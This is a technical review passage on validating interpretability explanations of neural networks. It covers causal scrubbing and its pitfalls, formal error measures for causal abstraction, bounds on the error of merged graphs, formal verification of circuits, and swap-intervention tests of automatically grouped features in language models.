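Most of these experiments test whether something is irrelevant, but hypothesis 5 also contains a value merge. It sorts tokens into "typical" and "atypical" ones, and takes the head's attention pattern from another text with the same class of token at that position. A token after "a" is atypical, and so is the word "to". The head looks two tokens back in the first case and one in the second, so the merge treats two different states as equal. The write-up acknowledges that the hypothesis is somewhat wrong. The score still rises from 86%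 to 89%, because sorting tokens into two classes loses less information than putting them all in one.

Redwood Research also tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Hypotheses about three heads, and about how some of them get their information, recovered 84% or 88%, depending on which details were included. Combining all the claims reduced the score to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more exchanges. The test of the combined hypothesis mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run.

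These percentages aren't comparable with those for induction, because the baseline for the brackets came from randomly shuffling the correct answers. The baseline loss was also very high, since a confident model has a huge loss when it is wrong. At 72% recovered, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, whereas always predicting the overall probability that a string is balanced would give a loss of only 0.57. One of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

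### Exchanging the whole group or each member separately

The natural way to exchange a merged node's states is to take all the members' values from one input. This tests whether only the summary matters, for combinations of values that occur together. Taking each member's value from a different input with the same summary tests the much stronger claim that each member carries the relevant information by itself.

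In the running example, suppose a and b come from two separate inputs with S = 1. Then a and b are each 1 half the time, so the new state can be (0,0) or (1,1), and the exchange no longer preserves S. The average squared change in y on these inputs rises from 2 to 3.5. Even an exact merge can fail this test. If y were 2a + 2b, exchanging the whole state would never change y, but drawing a and b separately would change it half the time.

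Separate draws make sense when the hypothesis is that the members are copies of one another. For example, someone who claims that each "Digital" feature in the acronym example signals only that the word is "digital" could take each feature's activation from a different text containing that word. However, the features respond to the word in different cases and contexts, so this could switch on all of them or none. A failure would count against the claim that the features are copies, but their total could still be a good summary.

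Separate draws can also make a hypothesis look better. If two members each add the same random error to the output, with variance v, their combined error has variance 4v. Drawing the members from unrelated inputs reduces this to 2v. Redwood Research lists this among the ways a false hypothesis can score well. By default, the algorithm takes all the irrelevant inputs to a node from the same random example. Otherwise the result would depend on whether someone had represented an attention layer as one node or as a separate node for each head.

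### Errors that cancel

In the running example, exchanging (1,0) for (0,1) lowers y by 2, and the reverse exchange raises it by 2. If the mixed states are equally common, the average output doesn't change, so a researcher who compared only average outputs would conclude that the merge was perfect.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) found that the same thing can happen with average losses. One test network adds up several digits, the last of which is either −1 or 1, and then wrongly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last digit doesn't matter. Resampling that digit reduces the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, raises it to 4 in another quarter, and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Random answers have an average error of about 6, so this can happen even when the network does much better than chance.

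The method did better on a network that adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had no loss, nor did the order with the first two digits swapped, and the loss generally grew with the number of wrong steps. Cancellation seems most likely when the network makes many mistakes, because a false hypothesis can then improve some answers while making others worse.

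One reply to the post suggests comparing the original and scrubbed losses on each example before averaging, which would expose the error in the digit test. Another suggestion is to look for the permitted exchanges that do the most damage. A worst case is harder to hide, but it gives less information about how wrong the hypothesis is overall. One of the method's authors defends averages, pointing out that a researcher may only want to explain why a model performs well on average, and needn't reproduce random noise in its answers. That is reasonable for a claim about performance, but a merged graph is supposed to predict what happens on particular inputs, so comparing individual outputs is more appropriate.

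Leaving out components that lower performance can hide errors too. On the Dallas prompt, if a hypothesis treats the feature that suppresses "Austin" as irrelevant, resampling will usually switch it off, and the model will do better. That gain could offset the damage from a bad merge elsewhere in the graph.

### Passing by claiming little

A hypothesis that permits no exchanges can't fail. With the summary T = 3a + b, which identifies each of the four states, each state can only replace itself, so the recovered loss is 100%. A large supernode can pass for the same reason if its summary is so detailed that no two prompts share a value. The dataset can also be too small to contain a match. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with particular names at six particular positions, which probably has no match anywhere on the web.

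The test also can't distinguish between two descriptions that sort the inputs the same way. If every prompt about Texas in the dataset is also about oil, exchanging states can't show which label is right. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that a broad claim about what part of a network computes doesn't specify how it computes it. For example, a network can determine whether x₀ > x₁ for positive numbers by comparing 1/x₀ with 1/x₁, and the hypothesis "it checks whether x₀ > x₁" still passes perfectly.

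Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. For a supernode, the adversary could split the group in two or add a feature that the original hypothesis left out. If a small addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis was missing something important.

### Unnatural combinations and later use

Redwood Research prefers resampling to setting activations to zero or to their average, because the network produces each resampled activation on a real input. Zero and average values may never occur, and they remove variation that later layers might depend on. But any swap between inputs, including resampling, may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, and later layers may react to it in unusual ways.

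*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption it lists is that copying activations between runs doesn't switch on a dormant circuit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the replacement values, the performance measure and the reference data can all affect the result, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. A failed exchange is therefore better evidence against a merge if the exchange also fails when the two inputs are very similar outside the group.

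Causal scrubbing is still influential, but its standard is hard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained to have few non-zero weights, which should make their circuits easier to isolate. Even these circuits weren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. One of its conditions alone was much harder to meet than average-value ablation, so the paper used the weaker ablation test and also checked that removing the supposedly relevant parts destroyed performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate circuits.

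Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing causal scrubbing, partly because its own explanations scored so poorly. One of the method's authors later thought that few people had built on it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that people had used it with some success on small models and that an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well. Exchanging the states of a single supernode is much simpler than scrubbing a whole network, and it doesn't require an explanation of everything else the model does.

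## How large can the error of a merged graph be?

In the running example, where y = 3a + b and the merged graph predicts 2S, the graph is exact on 90% of naturally occurring inputs and off by 1 on the rest, which are the mixed states. Its error therefore averages 0.1 but is 1 at worst. Neither figure alone shows both how wrong the graph is in the mixed states and how rare those states are. There are several formal measures of error, and the same graph can have a small error on one and a large error on another.

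### Average and worst-case error

An exact merge gives the same result whether one intervenes first or summarises first. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, let the two results differ and measure the distance between them. If u is the input, i is an intervention on the detailed model L, and d is a distance between states of the merged graph H, then

worst-case error = max over u and i of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) ).

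If the two models describe their inputs differently, Beckers and colleagues also translate u, using the translation that makes the error smallest. A worst-case error of at most α means that predictions are within α of the truth for every input and every allowed intervention. The worst-case error is zero only if the merge is exact.

The result depends on which interventions the researcher allows, since some of them create states that no input produces.

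When inputs have known probabilities, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over inputs with an average but keep the maximum over interventions. In the running example, the error is still 1 because setting (a, b) to (1, 0) causes an error of 1 on every input. Another version also averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention on the merged node. In their example, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this should count for little because it is very unlikely with a heater and a fan. This version doesn't reduce the error for S = 1 either, since both ways of reaching it are mixed states. The figure of 0.1 comes from averaging over the group's natural states as well.

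A further measure is the probability that the error reaches some size β. Interchange intervention accuracy is closely related, since it is one minus the share of swaps with any mismatch in the output. For the natural states of the running example, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Value | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.1 | At most 20% of inputs have an error of 0.5 or more |
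| Share of inputs with an error of at least 0.5 | 10% | The other 90% have an error below 0.5 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | No prediction of y is off by more than 1 |

The guarantee in the first row follows from Markov's inequality. If more than 20% of inputs had an error of at least 0.5, the mean error would be above 0.1.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d to the researcher, who might give some variables more weight than others. For a supernode diagram, d could cover only the final logits or also the total activation of every supernode. The same diagram can have a small error under the first choice and a large one under the second, so the error means little unless the researcher also reports d.

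### Comparing probabilities

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a merged graph can predict probabilities too. Rischel, in *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, developed a theory of simplified causal models that are only approximately right. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, give the formula for Rischel's measure, the interventional consistency error. For an intervention on group X and its effect on group Y, it is

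E(X, Y) = D( τ_Y ∘ μ, ν ∘ τ_X ).

Here τ_X and τ_Y summarise the two groups, μ gives the probabilities of Y's detailed states after an intervention on X, and ν is the merged graph's version of μ. The small circle means "after", so on the first route we intervene and then summarise, and on the second we summarise and then use the merged graph. The overall error is the largest E over all non-overlapping pairs of groups or sets of groups.

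D is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For probability distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2,

D(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) ), where KL(p, m) = Σ p log₂(p/m).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) explains the measure with a game. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or draw a result from the model. The other player sees the result, estimates the probability that it is real, and earns a score based on the logarithm of that estimate. The best possible average score is D². If D is close to 0, even a perfect player can hardly tell the model's results from real ones.

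This makes D a poor measure for activations. In state (1, 0), y is 3 and the merged graph predicts 2. The two values differ, so D is 1, and it would still be 1 if the prediction were 2.99. D is better suited to next-token probabilities, because tokens have no natural order or distance.

Suppose instead that the merged graph predicts probabilities for y, and that for S = 1 it gives 3 and 1 a probability of ½ each. The actual value in state (1, 0) is always 3, so D is about 0.56. Rischel and Weichwald use a different version of the measure, which starts from an intervention on the merged node. The researcher has to specify how to carry out this intervention in the detailed model, for example by tossing a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then y is 3 or 1 with equal probability, as the merged graph predicts, so the error is 0. A low score on this version therefore supports predictions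 for the chosen mix of states, but not for any particular state.

### Simplifying in several steps

Researchers usually simplify a graph in stages, for example by pruning it, merging the remaining features into groups, and then merging some of the groups. Rischel and Weichwald prove that when error is measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, the combined error of two successive simplifications is at most the sum of their individual errors. Adding up the errors of each stage therefore gives an upper bound on the total error.

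With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the error of two successive simplifications can exceed the sum of their separate errors. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a model of a room with two air conditioners. The first simplification removes the effect of one air conditioner on the temperature, and the second removes the effect of the other. With both at their highest setting, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the first and last models is 1.52. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest level 39% of the time, and the final model almost never does. Rischel and Weichwald show that the divergence for each step can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the first and last models is arbitrarily large. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors for the two steps are 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37, which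 is less than their sum.

When error is measured as a distance between values, the bound on the total error depends on whether the merge or the approximation comes first. Beckers and colleagues show that an exact merge followed by an approximation with error α gives a total error of at most α. If the approximation comes first, the total error can be as large as kα, where k is the most that the merge stretches the differences between the approximate and original states. For example, if pruning changes each of 40 features by at most 0.1 and the researcher then merges them by summing their activations, the sum can be off by as much as 4.

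The same problem affects the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Rischel and Weichwald point out that errors measured this way add up only if no step enlarges differences. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem because it does not depend on how far apart values are, which is also why 2 and 2.99 came out as equally wrong.

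Rischel and Weichwald argue against measures that need a distance between values, because the researcher has to decide how much each new high-level variable matters before knowing whether the variable is any good. They add that someone who knows what the model is for could test it on that task directly. But logits and activations already have numerical scales, and an error of 0.01 in a logit matters much less than an error of 10. For merged circuits, it seems better to use an ordinary distance for logits and activations, track the stretching, and use the Jensen–Shannon distance only for output probabilities.

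Errors can be added across successive simplifications of a whole graph, but not across successive arrows within one graph. Zennaro and colleagues give a counterexample in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly, but the simplified model leaves out the direct effect. That model can predict X's effect on Y and Y's effect on Z exactly and still get X's effect on Z wrong. Two groups can also pass when the researcher changes each alone but fail when the researcher changes both together. Testing every arrow of a supernode diagram separately therefore doesn't establish the error at the output.

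### A bound on the output error

One can bound the output error by going through the graph in stages, as long as each stage includes everything that later stages depend on. Let s be the actual summary values at one stage, ŝ the merged graph's predictions for them, and g the rule it uses to predict the next stage. The bound rests on two assumptions:

- Given the actual summary values, g predicts the next ones to within δ.
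- g amplifies differences by at most a factor L, so |g(s) − g(ŝ)| ≤ L|s − ŝ|.

If s′ is the actual state of the next stage, the triangle inequality gives

|s′ − g(ŝ)| ≤ |s′ − g(s)| + |g(s) − g(ŝ)| ≤ δ + L|s − ŝ|.

In words, the new error is at most the error from this stage plus the amplified error from earlier ones. Suppose there are three merged stages, each introduces an error of at most 0.1, and later stages amplify differences by at most 1.5. The error is at most 0.1 after the first stage, 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 after the second, and 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475 after the third. Separating the contributions gives

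0.1 × 1.5² + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.475.

A researcher can calculate L from the merged graph alone, which is small. Finding δ is harder because it has to hold for every input and intervention the bound applies to. The largest error in a sample of tests may be smaller than the true maximum.

For n stages, the bound is δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). The research model used for the acronym tests has 18 layers. With one stage per layer and the same δ and L, the bound is about 295. If L were 0.5, the bound would stay below 0.2 for any number of stages.

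For large networks, the bound is usually loose because it assumes that every stage makes its largest possible error, that all the errors have the same direction, and that each later stage amplifies them as much as it can. Real errors often cancel. For example, in state (1, 0), the merged graph predicts 2 for both y = 3a + b and z = a + 3b, whose actual values are 3 and 1. If a later component adds them, the bound allows an error of 2, but the actual error is 0. Independent errors also tend to partly offset each other. If the three contributions above were independent, averaged zero, and had typical sizes of 0.225, 0.15 and 0.1, their total would typically be about 0.29.

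L also has to allow for a feature being on, even though a feature that stays off passes on no error. If a feature's activation jumps from zero to some minimum value at its threshold, an arbitrarily small error can switch it on, so no finite L works. One would then have to show separately that the feature's input stays away from the threshold.

### A perfect score for an empty graph

Zennaro and colleagues give an example in which the error alone would lead a researcher to choose a useless model. When they simplify a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer to two variables, smoking and health, the interventional consistency error is about 0.385. The error falls to 0 when they simplify the original model to a single node with one possible value. That value always matches the original model's simplified output, so the error is 0 even though the simplified model doesn't predict anything.

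To detect this, they compare results at the detailed level as well. Doing so requires a way back from a summary to the detailed states behind it, and they use one that spreads probability evenly over all states with the same summary. An intervention can set either the detailed values or the summary, and the comparison can use either level, which gives four measures:

- *Interventional consistency (IC)* sets detailed values and compares summaries.
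- *Interventional information loss (IIL)* sets detailed values and compares detailed results.
- *Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL)* sets a summary and compares summaries.
- *Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC)* sets a summary and compares detailed results.

The table applies them to three ways of simplifying the running example. In the first, the only output is y, and for S = 1 the merged graph again gives 3 and 1 equal probability. The second merges the two outputs, y and z, into y + z. The third merges all group states into one state and all outputs into one output. The way back from the outputs includes only the four pairs of y and z that occur.

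| Measure | Output y | Outputs merged into y + z | One state for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| IIL | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| ISIL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ISC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the outputs makes the graph perfectly consistent, because y + z always equals 4S. But the information loss stays at 0.56, because state (1, 0) always produces y = 3 and z = 1, while a total of 4 could equally come from y = 1 and z = 3. With a single state, the loss rises to 0.74 because any of the four pairs is possible. The last two measures are zero throughout because they average over the group's states in the same proportions that the merged graph uses. Zennaro and colleagues prove that IIL is never smaller than any of the other three.

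Simulations by Zennaro and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which simplification looks best. They searched for the best two-variable version of a larger lung cancer model, first by minimizing IC and then by minimizing IIL. The IC version closely matched the detailed model's health predictions: for non-smokers, the two models gave probabilities of 0.600 and 0.607 for the same outcome. With the IIL version, the two probabilities were 0.498 and 0.413. But the IIL version did better when they translated the simplified result back to the detailed level and used it to predict car accidents. For smokers, the correct probability was 0.766, and the IIL version gave 0.680 while the IC version gave 0.341.

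A supernode diagram meant to be read only at the level of groups should therefore have a low IC. For predicting what individual features will do, IIL matters more. In either case, reporting IC alone does not show how much the diagram leaves out. But spreading probability evenly is a questionable way to recover the members' values, and Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it may be physically meaningless. For a supernode, it would be more sensible to use the mix of states seen on real prompts.

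The error also depends on which interventions are tested. With eight supernodes, the full IC error is the largest error over 6,050 ordered pairs of non-empty, non-overlapping sets of supernodes. Zennaro and colleagues also consider testing only the direct effects of each node's parents, which takes at most one test per node. In a second simulation, the goal was to predict how the environment affects lung cancer. Choosing a simplification by its worst error over a broad set of interventions gave worse predictions than choosing it by the direct effects alone. The broad set included many interventions that were irrelevant to this question.

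### When the inputs change

All the averages above can rise if the inputs change and mixed states become more common.

In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) choose a summary that limits the error caused by such changes. They consider every distribution of outside influences within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the one in the data, and look for the linear summary, a matrix T, with the smallest error under the worst of them. Their algorithm, DiRoCA, alternates between shifting the data to increase the error and adjusting T to reduce it.

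They also prove a bound on the error after a shift. Per data point, it is

worst-case mean squared error ≤ average of (e + ε_L‖T‖ + ε_H)²,

where the average is over interventions, e is the root-mean-square error on the original data, and ε_L and ε_H are the sizes of the shifts allowed in the detailed and simplified models. ‖T‖ is the most that T can stretch any difference. Adding up two members stretches differences by at most √2, and adding up 40 stretches them by at most √40, or about 6.3. If e is 0.3, ε_L is 0.1 and the simplified model doesn't shift, the bound is about 0.19 for two members and 0.87 for 40, compared with a mean squared error of 0.09 before the shift. A summary that adds up many features can therefore be accurate on the original prompts and still be very sensitive to new ones.

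Felekis and colleagues tested the method on causal models with three and six variables, data from battery manufacturing, and coloured images of digits. The images were the largest case, with 32 × 32 pixels that T reduced to 64 values. When they added strong noise to all the test images, the error was about 22,200 for the version that ignores shifts and 215 for DiRoCA. DiRoCA's error fell to 48 with the best-performing shift size, though they identified that size from the test results. On the battery data, the improvement was small compared with the variation between runs. On the linear models, the version that ignores shifts did slightly better when there was little or no noise.

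They also prove how large a shift one should allow for to cover the true distribution with high probability when the sample is limited. For a large enough sample of size N in d > 2 dimensions, this size shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes 64 times as much data with six variables and 2¹⁰⁰ times as much with 100 variables. The theorem is therefore no practical guide for a graph with hundreds of features, and the researcher would have to choose the size by testing on different kinds of prompts.

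### What random tests can certify

Random testing doesn't require any assumptions about the network's structure. Suppose a test fails if the merged graph's prediction is off by more than some tolerance, and the true failure rate is p. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a researcher who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

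This holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Even a thousand tests give little evidence about swaps that move a group's members separately if every tested swap moved them together, or about other prompts if every tested prompt came from one template.

A run of successful tests does not limit the worst-case error either. If mixed states made up 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 random tests would miss them all about 37% of the time, and the worst-case error would still be 1. Searching deliberately for failures is more likely to find rare ones, but it does not estimate how often they happen.

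The tests must also be independent of how the researcher chose the grouping. Someone who tries 20 groupings on the same 1,000 tests and picks one that never fails can only claim, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 0.6%, because any of the 20 could have passed by chance. Running new tests on the chosen grouping makes this correction unnecessary.

Sampling can also bound the mean error if the largest possible error is known. If no error can exceed 1 and the mean over 1,000 independent tests is 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true mean is below 0.14. Without a known maximum, sampling gives no such guarantee, because a very rare but enormous error could dominate the mean.

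### Proofs over regions of inputs

To rule out every failure in a continuous range of inputs, one needs a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, produce such proofs for circuits in small image networks. They require that

|circuit(x) − network(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in a region Z,

where Z contains every image that differs from a few chosen ones by at most ε in each pixel. For the classifiers, they compare the score of the correct class.

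Their method copies the network, fixes everything outside the circuit at zero in the copy, and feeds the same input to both. The two then form one larger network, and an existing verification program can analyse its outputs. The program calculates limits on how far the outputs can differ, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues go through the components one by one, removing each if the program can prove that the requirement still holds.

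They compared these circuits with ones found by checking the same requirement only on the chosen images:

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, proved | Mean time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
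| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits needed few extra components. But the comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because each sampled circuit had to match the network on only three images, and a single bad point in the region counts as a failure. The comparison doesn't show that a circuit passing 1,000 random tests in the region would fail often.

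The regions are also small. For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the proved circuits kept about 29 of the 31 neurons on average, too many to explain much about the network.

A second kind of proven guarantee holds for any values that inputs in the region produce in the components outside the circuit, rather than with those components fixed at zero. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average values met this requirement between 33% and 63% of the time.

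All these guarantees concern pruned circuits, but the approach could in principle work for merged groups. One would give the network and the merged graph the same input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between each group's actual summary and the predicted one. The main obstacle is size, because exact verification is NP-hard even for networks of simple piecewise-linear units, and the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. The largest network in these experiments had 72 components, while the graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features, drawn from a replacement model with far more. Attention also adds operations that are harder to bound than the simple units in these image networks.

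## How have groupings made by people and by algorithms done in causal tests?

In 2026, three studies grouped components automatically and tested the groups by intervening on language models. The interventions usually moved the answer in the direction the groups' labels suggest. On the one graph that allowed a direct comparison, automatic groups did about as well as groups made by people. None of the studies measured the merging error, so we still don't know how well a merged node predicts what its members do.

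### Three ways to form groups

Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to varied prompts, a method they call probe prompting. They vary the prompts because a single one can be misleading. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is active on the word "is", which suggests that it responds to that word. To check, they use a language model to write four or five new prompts about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Across these prompts the feature is most active on "is", "the" and "as", just before the word "capital", so it is labeled "Say (capital)". Fixed rules determine each feature's role and name. Under one rule, a feature counts as a detector for a word if its strongest response falls on that word in at least 80% of the prompts, and on no other word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

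ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, groups neurons with similar causes and effects. For each prompt, it estimates how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the likely next tokens. Let A be the cosine similarity between two neurons' lists of input contributions on a prompt, and C the similarity between their lists of output contributions. The overall similarity is

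S = average over shared prompts of 2A⁺C⁺ / (A⁺ + C⁺),

where A⁺ and C⁺ are A and C with negative values replaced by zero. Shared prompts are those on which both neurons survive pruning, and neurons with no shared prompts have a similarity of zero. A standard method called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researcher asks for.

In the running example with both outputs, y = 3a + b and z = a + 3b, C is 0.6. If a and b had identical input contributions, A would be 1 and their similarity would be 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If y were the only output, C would also be 1, since a and b both push y in the same direction. ADAG would then give them a similarity of 1, although their plain sum gives wrong predictions whenever a and b differ.

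Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. They prompt a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The same model then sorts the descriptions into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential features. A last pass merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. They don't give the model any feature's layer, position or connections to other features. The process costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features.

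### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo ran the largest causal test, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Oakland, they suppress the features in the groups for Oakland, California and Sacramento, activate those in the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and check whether the model now answers "Austin".

To do this, they add −2 times the usual contribution of each source feature and, by default, 20 times that of each target feature. These changes are much larger than those in an interchange intervention, which copies the values that the target prompt produces. Attention can change in response, so the method doesn't guarantee direct effects, whereas fixing attention does.

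They count a swap as successful if the target answer or one of its main words appears in the ten tokens that the model generates, or if the first token is part of the answer. They chose this rule after checking outputs by hand and finding that a stricter one rejected many correct answers. The rule sometimes accepts weak results. For example, a swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies* counted as a success even though the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely.

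The test covered four kinds of question, each with an intermediate step. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps for the labelled groups and for two controls:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
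| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The result for painters may be weak because first names such as "Claude" and "Pablo" have many uses outside painting, and because error nodes make up 17% of these graphs, the highest share of the four.

### What the controls hold constant

For the random control, Birardi and Paulo replace the labelled features with the same number of random features from the same layers, drawn from outside all the groups related to the question. If changing that many features in those layers were enough to redirect the answer, the random sets would redirect it too.

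Labelled features might still do better because they have more influence on the output. The other control therefore ranks all the features in each graph by influence and takes just enough from the top to match the total influence of the labelled set. This usually requires fewer features, so each control matches the labelled set in either number or influence, but not both.

Chosen and random features may also differ in how active they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each chosen set of features with 20 random sets of the same size whose members are active about as often and as strongly. Switching off the chosen sets lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the dictionary, and switching off the matched sets lowered it less. Birardi and Paulo don't match activity, but their random features were strong enough to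 matter, since they usually removed the original answer.

On the state capitals, the labelled groups did far better than the influence control, which used the most influential features. The labelled groups alone succeeded on 1,686 pairs, compared with five for the control alone. For painters, this comparison covered 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled groups alone succeeded on eight and the control alone on three, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the conference abstract, states that the groups steer as predicted in all four domains, which is too strong for the painters.

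The figures for random features are also inconsistent. On the state capitals, individual random sets at the default strength have a success rate of 4.6%, but the best of three sets at several strengths has a rate of only 0.7%. Under the same scoring rule, the best of several attempts can't do worse than the average attempt. Both figures are far below 72.8%, so the main comparison still holds.

### Human and automatic groups on the Dallas graph

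People had grouped only the Dallas graph by hand, so Birardi and Paulo compared human and automatic groups on swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas. The automatic groups redirected the answer to "Austin" for 40 states and the human groups for 38, a difference too small to favour either. Using the 100 most influential features instead redirected only six answers, the best result for any number of features tried, and using the top 200 redirected one.

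The comparison covers only the features that the researchers activated. They suppressed the source state with automatic groups in every condition, because nobody had grouped the other 49 graphs by hand.

The human groups had similar success with far fewer features, an average of four per run compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups. This suggests that many features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for this swap, but a joint intervention can't show which ones. In other cases, a large group does seem necessary. For example, swaps to Facebook's founder worked with all 67 chosen features but never with just the ten most influential.

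A further control redirected none of the 49 answers. It is called random in the main text, but according to the appendix it used the human-chosen features with their group labels shuffled. This is closer to a test of the grouping itself, because it keeps the same pool of features and changes which ones count as "Texas" or "Austin". But the features activated with shuffled labels had less than a third of the total influence of those activated with correct labels, so weaker interventions may explain part of the failure.

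### Choosing the best combination for each pair

The success rates above come from choosing the best result for each pair. Every question has an input (the city), an intermediate step (the state) and an answer (the capital), and Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the groups for these. If a swap failed at strength 20, they also tried a range of weaker strengths. The next table shows how the percentage of successes rises with each choice:

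| Question | All three parts | Best combination for all pairs | Best combination for each pair | After also searching strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.5 | 43.6 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Authors | 5.6 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Founders | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Painters | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 18.9 |

Choosing the best of seven attempts can make a modest success rate look high. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 79% of pairs. The second column of percentages is a better guide for someone who has to decide which groups to change before seeing the result. A researcher might be able to improve on those percentages by choosing a combination on some sources and testing it on the others, since the same combination often works for many sources when the target state is fixed.

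The controls had fewer options. For each pair, the random control used the best of three random sets, and both controls allowed a search over strengths, but neither allowed a choice among combinations of groups. That choice made a large difference in an earlier version of the Dallas experiment, which gave the most influential features the automatic labels and the same choice of combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states with the choice, and for 6%, 12% and 2% without it.

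Birardi and Paulo reasonably call the later version the fair one, because about 90% of the top 21 features were in the labelled groups, and the earlier control used those groups' labels. But the later version tests seven combinations of the labelled groups and only one for the control. A better control would randomly split the most influential features into three parts and test the same seven combinations of those parts.

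One comparison involves no selection. With all three parts at strength 20, the labelled groups beat individual random sets by 31.4% to 4.6% on state capitals, 6.7% to 0% on authors, 23.5% to 0.5% on founders and 4.4% to 0% on painters. The labels clearly carry information, but the margins are much smaller than in the headline results.

The grouped graph also fails to predict what happens when groups are activated together. In the graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin", so activating all three should help at least as much as activating two. But adding the character to the book and author lowered success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Overshooting explains some of the drop, since searching for a better strength raised success with all three parts to about 16% for authors and 43% for state capitals. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features mostly represent what the model has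 read and interfere with producing a new answer.

### Suppressing an answer is easier than redirecting it

Random features rarely produced the new answer, but they often suppressed the original one. They did so more often than the labelled features for authors (88.1% against 64.4%), founders (87.4% against 64.4%) and painters (74.4% against 37.8%). The labelled features suppressed the original answer more often only for state capitals (92.8% against 83.4%).

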